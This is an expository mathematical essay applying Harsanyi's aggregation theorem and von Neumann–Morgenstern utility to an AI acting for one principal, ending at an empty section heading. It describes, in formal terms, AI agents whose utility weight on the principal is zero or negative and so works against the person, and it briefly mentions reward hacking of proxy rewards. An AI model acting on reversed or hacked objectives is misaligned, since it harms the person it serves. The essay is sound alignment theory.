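# When an AI must share one person's utility function: Harsanyi's theorem with a single principal

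## Lotteries, expected utility and what it means to share someone's preferences

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics that connects a group's preferences under risk with those of its members. The economist John Harsanyi presented it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) as support for utilitarianism, and most later discussion has been about whether it provides that support. The theorem also covers a group of one, where it connects a single person's preferences with those of whoever acts on the person's behalf. If an AI system acts for the person, the theorem bears on a basic question of AI alignment, namely how much room the AI has for goals of its own if it never departs from the person's rankings.

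Both versions rest on expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk.

### Outcomes and lotteries

An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out. It has to cover everything the person might care about, so some writers include a great deal in each outcome. In *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, Hänni (2023) defines an outcome as an entire history of the world. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) study AI systems that learn from a numerical reward, and define outcomes as sequences of observations and actions.

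Three outcomes are enough for most purposes here. Call them bad, middling and good, and suppose a person prefers good to middling and middling to bad. Two outcomes would be too few, because any two people who prefer good to bad would rank all gambles between those outcomes the same way.

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, adding up to one. With outcomes in the order bad, middling, good, the lottery L = (0.7, 0.3, 0) is a 70% chance of bad and a 30% chance of middling. An outcome that is sure to happen also counts as a lottery, with probability one. The probabilities in a lottery are given as part of the option, whereas a mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has to form her own view of the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats her case separately for that reason.

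Lotteries combine. The mixture pL + (1−p)M means: play L with probability p, and otherwise play M. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives an example that fits the three outcomes. Let L be as above, let M = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and let p = 0.6. Then the mixture has

- bad: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5
- middling: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.3
- good: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

so 0.6L + 0.4M = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is again a lottery. The theory treats the two-stage gamble and the one-stage list as the same object. If somebody enjoys the suspense of a second draw, the suspense has to go into the description of the outcomes.

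### The four axioms

L ≽ M means that a person finds L at least as good as M. Strict preference, L ≻ M, means that L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not. Indifference, L ∼ M, means that both hold. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such a ranking can be represented by numbers if it meets a few conditions. The usual modern version has four conditions, called the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms.

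*Completeness.* For any L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this, but someone who has no view on how justice compares with mercy does not.

*Transitivity.* If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. A person who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water. The usual defence is that a person whose preferences run in a circle will make a series of trades, paying a little for one of them, and end up with what they started with but less money.

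*Continuity* requires that if L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1−p)N ∼ M for some probability p from 0 to 1. For instance, some gamble between good and bad is exactly as attractive as middling for sure. People sometimes object that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a reply: the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

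*Independence.* For any L, M and N, and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with fruit and a weighted coin. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", whatever the weighting, because the two gambles differ only in which fruit you get on heads. Independence is the most disputed of the four, and people violate it in well-known experiments.

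Independence must hold in both directions, as its "if and only if" says, but some presentations state only the forward half. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, good and bad, and a person is indifferent among all lotteries with any chance of good but prefers each of them to bad for sure. This ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. It also satisfies the forward half of independence, because mixing can never remove a chance of good. Yet no assignment of utilities fits it, because if good has a higher utility than bad, good for sure must have a higher expected utility than a coin flip between them. The backward half rules the ranking out. The person is indifferent between good for sure and an even chance of good or bad. Both contain a half share of good, and removing that share from each leaves good ∼ bad, which contradicts the person's strict preference for good.

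### The representation theorem

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. The vNM theorem is that a ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, one number for each outcome x, such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x).

Here L(x) is the probability of x under L, and each sum is an expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. So a person who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries as if they were computing this average. Li has written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

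Hänni gives a compact construction of u, which starts from the person's best and worst outcomes. (If the person is indifferent between these two, every lottery is equally good and a constant u will do.) By continuity, each outcome x is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and u(x) is defined as the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, replacing each outcome in a lottery L with its matching gamble leaves the lottery equally good. The result is a single gamble between the best and the worst, in which the total chance of the best is Σ L(x)·u(x), the expected utility of L. A person who prefers the best outcome to the worst prefers a bigger chance of the best, so ranking lotteries by expected utility reproduces the person's ranking.

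For the three outcomes, set u(bad) = 0 and u(good) = 1. Only middling is left to measure. Suppose the person is indifferent between middling for sure and an even chance of good or bad. Then

u(middling) = 0.5 × u(good) + 0.5 × u(bad) = 0.5.

The 0.5 comes from the person's choice, not from asking how pleasant middling is. If the person had needed a 75% chance of good to give up middling, the utility of middling would have been 0.75. If they had needed only a 10% chance, it would have been 0.1, barely above the utility of bad. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) measures utility the same way, using a banana, a strawberry and a coconut.

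With u = 0, 0.5, 1 in hand, the lotteries from before have these expected utilities:

| Lottery | bad | middling | good | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| M | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.6L + 0.4M | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

The last figure also equals 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.65, because the expected utility of a mixture is always the same mixture of the expected utilities. This is a fact about averages, and most of what follows about Harsanyi's theorem is an application of it.

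In this theorem, "utility" describes a pattern of preferences, not the mechanism that produces them. Hänni notes that an agent can satisfy the axioms without being built as a utility maximizer or even having a concept of utility. This is convenient for AI, because we can ask what utility function fits a system's choices without first settling what, if anything, the system wants.

### How much of the utility function is real

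Setting bad at 0 and good at 1 was arbitrary, just as the zero point and the size of a degree are arbitrary in a temperature scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, and no thermometer reading could show either to be wrong. Multiplying the person's utilities by 100 gives 0 for bad, 50 for middling and 100 for good. Converting these as if from Celsius to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, gives 32, 122 and 212. All three sets of numbers represent the same preferences. Middling is halfway between bad and good in each set, and this reflects the person's preferences. Good is twice middling in the first two sets only because of where zero was placed, since 212 is not twice 122.

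In general, two utility functions u and v represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when v = a·u + b for some constants a > 0 and b. This is the uniqueness half of the vNM theorem, and such a v is called a positive affine transform of u.

One direction has a short proof. If v = a·u + b, then the expected value of v for any lottery is a times the expected value of u, plus b, because the probabilities add up to one. If a is positive, then of any two lotteries, the one with the higher expected u also has the higher expected v.

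For the other direction, suppose that u and v represent the same preferences, and that the person isn't indifferent to everything. Each outcome x is as good as a gamble with some chance p of best and 1−p of worst. That p belongs to the preferences, so it is the same p whichever function one uses:

u(x) = u(worst) + p·[u(best) − u(worst)]

v(x) = v(worst) + p·[v(best) − v(worst)]

Solve the upper line for p and put the result into the lower one. Out comes v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a is [v(best) − v(worst)] divided by [u(best) − u(worst)], and b is v(worst) − a·u(worst). Both brackets are positive, so a is too. (For a person who is indifferent to everything, u and v are both constant, and a = 1 works.)

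A transformation that only keeps the outcomes in order is not enough, because two parties can rank the outcomes the same way and still disagree about risks. For example, squaring the utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 0, 0.25 and 1, which leaves the order of the bad, middling and good outcomes unchanged. The original person was indifferent between the middling outcome and an even chance of good or bad. Someone with the squared utilities takes the gamble, because its expected utility is 0.5 and the middling outcome's is only 0.25.

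In this theory, two people share the same preferences if they rank every pair of lotteries the same way, or equivalently if one's utility function is a positive affine transform of the other's. They need not care equally strongly. Two people might rank all holidays, and all gambles over holidays, identically, even though one would be delighted with the top-ranked holiday and the other would find it only the least bad option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that utilities of this kind can't be used to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

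### From many people to one

The principal, H, is the person whose preferences the AI is meant to respect, and has utility function u. The AI is the agent, A, with utility function v. Bowling and colleagues similarly distinguish the designer who has a goal in mind from the learning system that is to pursue it.

If A ranked every pair of lotteries exactly as H does, uniqueness would imply that v = a·u + b, with a greater than zero. But "A never departs from H's rankings" can also mean any of four weaker things, called here the indifference condition, the strict-preference condition, the weak-preference condition and the no-reversal condition. Under each, H's judgments limit A's, but not the reverse. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) discusses the group counterparts of all four as versions of the Pareto principle, the idea that society should respect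 whatever its members agree on.

Harsanyi's theorem for groups uses the indifference version. Suppose that n people and society all rank lotteries in line with the vNM axioms, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones plus a constant, a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) states the result in this form. To see why a sum appears, take two people, Ann and Bob, and two coin flips. With the first coin, both get a treat on heads and neither does on tails. With the second, Ann gets a treat on heads and Bob gets one on tails. If each cares only about their own treat, each has an even chance either way and is indifferent, so society must be indifferent too. It therefore can't prefer the first coin for treating them alike, and this forces the utilities to add.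 To guarantee positive weights, society must respect people's preferences as well as their indifferences, as Mongin shows in a more general setting.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that if individual preferences are diverse enough, every possible vNM ranking is some weighted combination of them. The theorem then excludes nothing, provided the weights can be negative as well as positive. With three outcomes, two people are enough. If one has utilities 0, 0.5, 1 and the other has 0, 1, 0, any three numbers can be written as a weighted sum of these two lists plus a constant.

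With a single principal, the sum has one term, so the formula becomes v = a·u + b and nobody has to be weighed against anybody else. Hänni mentions this case in a footnote, as "a fun aside", but it is the only case that applies to an AI with one principal. If A satisfies the vNM axioms and is indifferent wherever H is, must v be H's utility function with a different zero and unit? And what, if anything, guarantees that a is greater than zero?

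## The theorem and its proof

Two of the four conditions together answer both questions. The indifference condition requires A to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever H is. The strict-preference condition requires A to strictly prefer one lottery to another whenever H does.

The theorem is as follows. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, H and A both satisfy the vNM axioms, and A meets the indifference and strict-preference conditions. Then there are constants a > 0 and b such that, for every outcome x,

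v(x) = a·u(x) + b.

The converse also holds: if v has this form, A ranks all lotteries as H does and so meets both conditions. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness*, give a similar if-and-only-if statement of Harsanyi's theorem for groups, which becomes the theorem above when the group has one member.

If H is indifferent between all lotteries, then u is constant. The indifference condition makes A indifferent between all lotteries too, so v is also constant, and the strict-preference condition never applies. The formula v = a·u + b still holds, but any value of a works with a suitable b, so a has no meaning here. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, set the group version of this case aside as hardly interesting. But if the principal doesn't care what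 happens, an AI that satisfies the indifference condition can't have goals of its own. From here on, we assume that H strictly prefers some lottery to another.

### Proof by calibration

The proof reuses the gambles from the proof that utility functions are unique up to zero and unit.

For any outcome x, H is indifferent between x for sure and a gamble that gives H's best outcome with probability p and H's worst with probability 1−p, where

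p = [u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)].

So far A has played no part. By the indifference condition, A must also be indifferent between x and this gamble, with the same p. Since A ranks lotteries by expected v,

v(x) = p·v(best) + (1−p)·v(worst).

"Best" and "worst" are still H's labels here, and A might not agree with them. Putting the value of p into this equation gives v(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a and b as in the uniqueness proof. In particular,

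a = [v(best) − v(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)]

The same a and b work for every x, so v is affine in u. H strictly prefers the best outcome to the worst, so by the strict-preference condition A does too. Both u and v are therefore higher at the best outcome than at the worst, so a is positive.

In the uniqueness proof, u and v had the same p because we assumed they represented the same preferences. Here, H alone determines p, and the indifference condition implies that the same p applies to A.

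Now run the proof on the three outcomes, with u = 0, 0.5, 1 for bad, middling and good. Suppose A's utilities are −4 for bad and 16 for good. H is indifferent between middling for sure and an even chance of good or bad, so A must be as well, and

v(middling) = 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × (−4) = 6.

So v = 20u − 4. The lottery L (70% bad, 30% middling) has an expected u of 0.15 and an expected v of −1, which is 20 × 0.15 − 4. M has an expected u of 0.65 and an expected v of 9.

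If A had put middling at 10 instead, it would turn down the coin flip between good and bad, and so break the indifference condition.

The proof needs a strict preference because an A that is indifferent wherever H is can still reverse every one of H's strict preferences. This happens, for example, when A's utilities for bad, middling and good are 16, 6 and −4, so that v = −20u + 16. Checking A's choice between good and bad once is enough to detect the reversal.

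### Counting the comparisons

The two conditions cover infinitely many pairs of lotteries, but with n outcomes the proof uses only n − 2 indifferences, one for each outcome other than the best and the worst, and one strict preference. Once A agrees on those, its own vNM axioms determine every other comparison.

Fewer than n − 2 indifferences would not be enough. The function v consists of n numbers, and each indifference gives one equation they must satisfy. With fewer than n − 2 equations, at least three of the numbers stay free. Choosing a and b accounts for only two, so some v that isn't of the form a·u + b would also satisfy the equations.

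The count assumes that each indifference is exact, meaning that A's p equals H's p. But *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that, for groups, the conclusion holds approximately when the assumptions nearly hold.

### The same proof as a picture

With three outcomes, the chances of bad and good determine a lottery, since the chance of middling is whatever remains. If we plot the chance of bad on the horizontal axis and the chance of good on the vertical axis, the lotteries fill a triangle. Middling for sure is at the origin, bad for sure is at the right-hand corner, and good for sure is at the top.

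Lotteries with the same expected utility lie on a straight line, and the lines for different levels of expected utility are parallel. Their slope is

[u(middling) − u(bad)] / [u(good) − u(middling)],

which is how much extra chance of good it takes to make up for each extra point of chance of bad. For H it is 0.5/0.5 = 1. One of H's lines runs from the origin to the point (0.5, 0.5), because H is indifferent between middling and the coin flip. For the person with the squared utilities 0, 0.25 and 1, the slope is only 0.25/0.75, or a third, so that person takes on a lot of extra risk for a small extra chance of good.

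A's indifference lines are parallel too, unless A is indifferent to everything. The indifference condition requires A to be indifferent along each of H's lines. Because each set of lines is parallel, if H and A share one line, they share them all. Things get better for H toward the top left, where the chance of good is higher and the chance of bad is lower. For A, they might get better toward the top left or the bottom right, or never change. A must share one strict preference of H's, which rules out the last two possibilities.

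The picture also shows why n − 2 indifferences are needed. With four outcomes, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron and the indifference lines become planes. Two directions are needed to fix the tilt of a plane, so two indifferences are needed. Each further outcome adds one dimension to the indifference sets and so requires one more indifference.

When there are too many outcomes to draw, we can look at changes to a lottery instead, as Hänni does for groups in a proof inspired by one of the economist Peter Hammond's. With one principal, we can write v as a multiple of u, plus a constant, plus a remainder w that is perpendicular to both u and the constant list (1, 1, …, 1). Because w is perpendicular to the constant list, its entries sum to zero, so adding a small multiple of w to the lottery that gives every outcome an equal chance produces another lottery. Because w is also perpendicular to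 u, this change leaves H's expected utility the same, so by the indifference condition it must leave A's the same too. But A's expected utility changes in proportion to the sum of the squares of w's entries, which is zero only if w is zero. So w is zero, and v = a·u + b.

In the example, H is indifferent only to changes that are multiples of (1, −2, 1), which take probability from middling and split it evenly between bad and good. Adding one sixth of this to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) gives (1/2, 0, 1/2), the coin flip again. A is indifferent to the change only if v(bad) − 2·v(middling) + v(good) = 0, which means v(middling) is halfway between v(bad) and v(good).

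### What changes when there is only one person

Calibration is harder with a group because different people usually need different values of p to match the same outcome, which leaves no shared indifference to carry over to society. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk avoid this problem by changing one person's outcome while holding everyone else's fixed. Most proofs for groups are more geometric, and they become very short when there is only one principal.

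Border (1985), in *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, uses a separating hyperplane. A similar argument works for one principal. If v were not a combination of u and a constant, a plane would separate v from all such combinations. The direction perpendicular to that plane would be a change in the lottery that matters to A but not to H, which contradicts the indifference condition.

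De Meyer and Mongin (1994), in *A Note on Affine Aggregation*, work with the set of utility values that the parties can reach, which has to be convex. With one principal, we can plot each lottery as a point, with its expected u on the horizontal axis and its expected v on the vertical axis. Mixing two lotteries gives a point on the segment between them, so the set of points is convex. The indifference condition rules out two points with one directly above the other, since H would be indifferent between those lotteries and A would not. A convex set with no two points on the same vertical line has no thickness, so it is a segment. Its slope is a, and the line through it crosses the vertical axis at height b.

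Coulhon and Mongin reach the same line by observing that the indifference condition makes v a function of u and that this function preserves mixtures. On an interval, the graph of such a function is a straight line. With several people, the function has several inputs, and Coulhon and Mongin need a lemma about convex sets to show that it is affine. Their argument doesn't require a best or a worst outcome, or even a finite list of outcomes.

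Coulhon and Mongin find Harsanyi's 1955 proof too indefinite and point out a technical mistake in the version he published in 1977. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin add that he tacitly assumed that, for each individual, there are two lotteries between which only that individual has a preference. Later proofs showed that this assumption was unnecessary. In a group of one, it excludes only the case where the person is indifferent between all lotteries.

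With one principal, the usual objections to Harsanyi's theorem as an argument for utilitarianism also don't apply. d'Aspremont and Mongin list three problems with the weights: some may be negative, they may not be unique, and they may depend on which utility functions are being added. Here, the strict-preference condition makes a positive, and a is unique once u and v are given. It depends on the scale of u, but multiplying u by 100 divides a by 100 and leaves A's choices the same. A also doesn't need to compare one person's gains with another's, a comparison that is hard to avoid when an AI serves a whole population. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses that case and says the obvious approach is to agree on a way to normalize everyone's utility functions and then add them up.

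The economist Amartya Sen also objected that Harsanyi's theorem does not define individual utility independently and then show that social welfare is the sum of individual utilities (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015). This matters for deriving utilitarianism, but the one-person theorem involves no sum and makes no claim about welfare, so u can be just a record of H's preferences.

### How much the two conditions leave to prove

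With both conditions, the theorem is nearly trivial. H's preferences are complete, so for any lotteries L and M, H prefers L, prefers M or is indifferent, and in each case A must have the same preference. A's ranking is therefore identical to H's. The argument doesn't use probabilities, so it would work equally well for options other than lotteries. It also doesn't need the assumption that A satisfies the vNM axioms, since a ranking identical to H's satisfies every axiom that H's does.

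The remaining step, from identical rankings to v = a·u + b, is the uniqueness half of the vNM theorem, for which Li also gives a machine-checked proof in Lean. Hänni goes in the opposite direction and derives uniqueness from the one-person case of Harsanyi's theorem.

The theorem for groups is not trivial in this way, because people disagree. If Ann prefers L and Bob prefers M, respecting unanimous judgments does not directly determine how society should rank that pair. The weighted sum follows only because society's ranking must also satisfy the vNM axioms. If everyone in the group has the same utility function, the group behaves like a single person. Kurata and Nakamura observe that Harsanyi's theorem then gives the planner that same function.

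But the calibration proof needed far less than the two conditions provide. It used only n − 2 indifferences and one strict preference, and the rest followed from A's expected-utility ranking. So the one-person theorem is nontrivial when A meets only one of the conditions, or agrees with H about only some lotteries. In those cases the stated agreement alone would allow A's ranking to differ from H's, and A's own axioms are needed to rule that out.

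### What a and b mean

If H's scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, then b = v(worst) and a = v(best) − v(worst). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the same formula for converting one person's utilities to a scale with different endpoints.

The constant b adds the same amount to the expected utility of every lottery, so it never affects a choice. The constant a is the number of A's units that correspond to one of H's. It doesn't measure how strongly A cares about H's goals or how hard A will work for them, since an AI with a = 20 makes the same choices as an AI with a = 0.001.

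This stops being true once somebody adds another term to v. Suppose a developer deducts 3 units from good because reaching it uses a lot of electricity. For simplicity let b be 0, so that before the deduction v is just a·u. The effect depends on a:

| a | v for bad, middling, good | v after the penalty | Chance of good at which A would swap middling for a gamble between good and bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
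| 200 | 0, 100, 200 | 0, 100, 197 | 50.8% |
| 20 | 0, 10, 20 | 0, 10, 17 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 1 | never |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, −1 | never |

Before the penalty, these four AIs had identical preferences, and each would have swapped at 50%, as H does. After it, the AI with a = 200 is slightly too cautious, the AI with a = 4 prefers middling to good, and the AI with a = 2 prefers even bad to good. The effects differ because dividing by a to convert the penalty to H's units gives 3/a, which is 1.5% of the distance from bad to good when a is 200 and 150% when a is 2.

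With a penalty c(x), A maximizes the expected value of a·u(x) + b − c(x). This looks like Harsanyi's sum for two people, with a as H's weight and −c(x) as the second person's contribution. So the weights still have to be chosen, although having a single principal seemed to make that unnecessary.

By the theorem, A still shares H's preferences after a penalty only if its new utility function is a positive affine transform of u. The penalty must therefore have the form k·u(x) + m, with k less than a. Subtracting the same amount from every outcome's utility meets this condition (k = 0). So does subtracting 0, 1.5 and 3 from the utilities of bad, middling and good when a is 20, which leaves 0, 8.5 and 17. When a is 2, the same deductions leave 0, −0.5 and −1, which reverses H's preferences.

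A penalty for using electricity is unlikely to have this form. If H minds the electricity use, u already includes that, and the penalty counts it a second time. If H doesn't mind, the penalty gives A a concern that H lacks, and the smaller a is, the more that concern affects what A does.

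## What each one-directional condition forces

The calibration proof used only a small part of the indifference and strict-preference conditions, so we now ask what each implies on its own. As before, H and A both satisfy the vNM axioms, H is not indifferent to everything, and each condition applies to all lotteries. We also write u(L) and v(L) for the expected values of u and v under a lottery L.

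### Indifference alone

The calibration proof uses a strict preference only in its last step, so the indifference condition alone gives v = a·u + b. Every value of a satisfies the condition, because if u(L) = u(M), then v(L) = v(M), so A is indifferent wherever H is.

There are infinitely many such utility functions, but they produce only the three rankings that appeared in the triangle:

- If a is positive, A ranks all lotteries as H does.
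- If a is negative, A wants the opposite of what H wants, like the AI with v = −20u + 16.
- If a is zero, v is constant and A doesn't care what happens.

The AI that wants nothing may sound harmless, but if it has to choose between bad and good for H, it might pick either.

If A has any strict preference, its weight on H's utility cannot be zero. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* makes the same point about groups, where at least one person's weight must be nonzero if the planner has any strict preference. With one principal, an AI that has a strict preference and meets the indifference condition therefore either shares H's preferences or exactly reverses them.

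A group can have good reasons to allow negative weights. If one member enjoys other people's suffering, the others may want that enjoyment to count against an option. With a single principal, nobody else's interests could justify a negative weight, and an AI with a negative a works against H.

### Weak preference

Under the weak-preference condition, whenever H finds L at least as good as M, so does A. This implies the indifference condition, because indifference is weak preference in both directions. Therefore v again has the form a·u + b.

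H also finds the best outcome at least as good as the worst. By the condition, A does too, so v(best) ≥ v(worst) and therefore a ≥ 0. Conversely, any a ≥ 0 satisfies the condition, because multiplying by a nonnegative number never reverses an inequality.

Weak preference therefore rules out an AI whose preferences are the opposite of H's, but still allows one that is indifferent between all lotteries. Such an AI finds every lottery at least as good as every other, so it finds the lotteries H prefers at least as good as the alternatives.

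### Strict preference, no reversal and the mixing argument

The strict-preference and no-reversal conditions apply directly only to pairs of lotteries that H ranks strictly. But they also limit how A can rank the other pairs, because A has to rank mixtures of those lotteries too, and H isn't indifferent between all of the mixtures.

Suppose that H is indifferent between L and M, but A strictly prefers L. Mix a little of H's worst outcome into L and a little of H's best outcome into M:

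L′ = (1−ε)L + ε·worst

M′ = (1−ε)M + ε·best

Here ε is a small probability. For H, the difference between the new lotteries is

u(M′) − u(L′) = (1−ε)[u(M) − u(L)] + ε[u(best) − u(worst)].

The first bracket is zero because H was indifferent between L and M, and the second is positive. So H strictly prefers M′ to L′, however small ε is.

For A, the difference is

v(L′) − v(M′) = (1−ε)[v(L) − v(M)] − ε[v(best) − v(worst)].

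The first bracket is positive because A prefers L to M. As ε shrinks, the first term approaches v(L) − v(M) and the second approaches zero. For a small enough ε, the total is positive, so A strictly prefers L′.

How small ε has to be depends on d = v(L) − v(M) and D = v(best) − v(worst). If D is zero or negative, any ε between 0 and 1 works. Otherwise, ε must be less than d/(d + D). If A only slightly prefers L, ε has to be tiny, but some ε always works.

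So A strictly prefers L′ while H strictly prefers M′, which breaks both conditions. Under either of them, then, A must be indifferent between L and M after all. Both conditions therefore imply the indifference condition, which gives v = a·u + b and leaves only the sign of a to settle:

- *No reversal.* If a were negative, A would strictly prefer H's worst outcome to H's best. So a is at least zero. It can be exactly zero, because an AI with no strict preferences never reverses one of H's.
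- *Strict preference.* H strictly prefers the best outcome to the worst, so A must as well. So a is greater than zero.

The strict-preference condition is thus enough for the whole theorem, and the indifference condition was redundant.

The no-reversal result is perhaps more surprising, since the condition asks only that A never strictly prefer a lottery when H strictly prefers the alternative. Yet if A has any strict preference at all, a can't be zero, and A must share H's preferences exactly. (Research on reward hacking uses a similar condition, under which a proxy reward is "unhackable" if no change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward.)

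The argument works in every case because it changes both lotteries. If L and M are both as good as H's best outcome, mixing that outcome into M doesn't improve it, but mixing the worst outcome into L still makes L worse. If both are as bad as the worst outcome, mixing the best outcome into M still improves M.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the same argument for a whole population, and calls the mixing step "sweetening the pot". The post replaces Harsanyi's assumption about indifference with the assumption that if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the AI. It also assumes that there are two options that everyone ranks in the same strict order, because the mixing step needs such a pair. For one principal, this means assuming that H isn't indifferent to everything. Without that assumption, the strict-preference and no-reversal conditions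 would never apply, and A could have any utility function.

The argument also requires A's preferences to be continuous, so that for a small enough ε, A still prefers L while H still prefers M′. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that first maximises u and uses its own tastes only to break exact ties, but such an AI violates the continuity axiom.

### From A's preferences to H's

So far, each condition has started from a judgment of H's and required something of A. We could also start from A's judgments and require, for example, that whenever A strictly prefers L to M, H does too.

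The condition "if A strictly prefers L to M, then H does too" is equivalent to the weak-preference condition. Its contrapositive is "if H does not strictly prefer L to M, then A does not either." Because both rankings are complete, not strictly preferring L to M is the same as finding M at least as good as L. So the condition requires that if H finds M at least as good as L, then A does too.

The same step turns "if A finds L at least as good as M, then H does too" into "if H strictly prefers M to L, then A does too". So reversing the direction of the weak-preference condition gives the strict-preference condition, and vice versa. The no-reversal condition is the same in both directions, because it only forbids H and A from having opposite strict preferences.

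Indifference behaves differently. Suppose that whenever A is indifferent between two lotteries, so is H. Then A can't be indifferent to everything, or H would be too. Calibrating with A's best and worst outcomes instead of H's gives u = c·v + d for some constants c and d. Since u isn't constant, c isn't zero, and we can solve for v:

v = u/c − d/c.

So a = 1/c, which can be positive or negative but not zero. This version excludes an AI that is indifferent among all outcomes, but it still allows one whose preferences are the reverse of the person's.

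| Condition | Values of a | What A's ranking can be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H indifferent → A indifferent | any | H's, its reverse, or total indifference |
| H finds L at least as good → so does A | a ≥ 0 | H's, or total indifference |
| H strictly prefers L → A does not strictly prefer M | a ≥ 0 | H's, or total indifference |
| H strictly prefers L → so does A | a > 0 | H's |
| A indifferent → H indifferent | a ≠ 0 | H's, or its reverse |
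| A finds L at least as good → so does H | a > 0 | H's |
| A strictly prefers L → so does H | a ≥ 0 | H's, or total indifference |
| A strictly prefers L → H does not strictly prefer M | a ≥ 0 | H's, or total indifference |

Each row lists exactly the values of a that satisfy its condition. If we also know that A strictly prefers one thing to another, we can rule out total indifference. Every row except the two about indifference then leaves only H's own ranking.

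The difference between a ≥ 0 and a > 0 matters when A chooses. Suppose A picks the available option it ranks highest and breaks ties arbitrarily. Under the strict-preference condition, A always picks one of H's favourites, because if H strictly preferred another option, A would too and would have picked differently. Under the weak-preference condition, H's favourites are always among A's favourites, but A may have others. An AI with a = 0 is indifferent among all options, so it can meet the weak-preference condition and still pick H's least preferred option every time.

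### Why two Pareto principles become one

Among the group versions of these conditions, the one about indifference is called Pareto indifference. For the others, the economist John Weymark's terms are useful:

- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers L to M, so does society.
- *Semistrong Pareto*: if everyone finds L at least as good as M, so does society.
- *Strong Pareto*: semistrong Pareto holds, and if in addition at least one person strictly prefers L, society strictly prefers L.

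The names vary between authors. In particular, McCarthy and colleagues give the name "weak Pareto" to the principle that Weymark calls semistrong.

In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato condenses Weymark's results into one theorem. Under Pareto indifference alone, the weights in society's utility function can have any sign. Adding semistrong Pareto makes them nonnegative, and adding strong Pareto makes them positive. With one person, there is only one weight, a, and the three conditions allow any a, a ≥ 0 and a > 0, respectively. d'Aspremont and Mongin note that Harsanyi suggested in 1955 that strong Pareto would rule out zero or negative weights.

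For a group, weak Pareto is between semistrong and strong Pareto in strength, as long as everyone agrees on at least one strict preference. Suppose everyone finds L at least as good as M. If we mix the better outcome from the agreed preference into L and the worse one into M, each with the same small probability, everyone strictly prefers the new L to the new M. By weak Pareto, society does too. Since this holds however small the probability is, society must find the original L at least as good as the original M, which is semistrong Pareto. The weights can therefore be nonnegative. Some can be zero, but not all, because society shares the agreed strict preference.

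Weak Pareto allows society to ignore Bob. Suppose society's utility function in the Ann and Bob example is Ann's. If both of them strictly prefer L, society does too, so weak Pareto holds. But if the only question is whether Bob gets a treat, which he wants and Ann doesn't care about, society is indifferent, which violates strong Pareto because Bob has a strict preference and Ann has no objection.

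When Ann is the only member, "everyone strictly prefers L" and "at least one person strictly prefers L" are the same statement, and so are "the weights are not all zero" and "all the weights are positive". Weak and strong Pareto both reduce to the strict-preference condition. Strong Pareto as Weymark defines it also includes the weak-preference condition, but the mixing argument shows that this adds nothing when A satisfies the vNM axioms. McCarthy and colleagues don't assume continuity, so they can't rely on that argument, and they list Pareto indifference as a separate assumption alongside strong Pareto.

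With more than one person, weak Pareto may never apply because people's preferences conflict. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* adapts an example from Weymark with three outcomes and two people. One person wants only the first outcome, the other wants only to avoid it, and the planner wants only the third. The two people never both strictly prefer one lottery to another, so weak Pareto never applies, and the planner can prefer the third outcome to the second even though both people are indifferent between them. With a single principal H, weak Pareto fails to apply only if H has no strict preferences.

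### The price of a favourite colour

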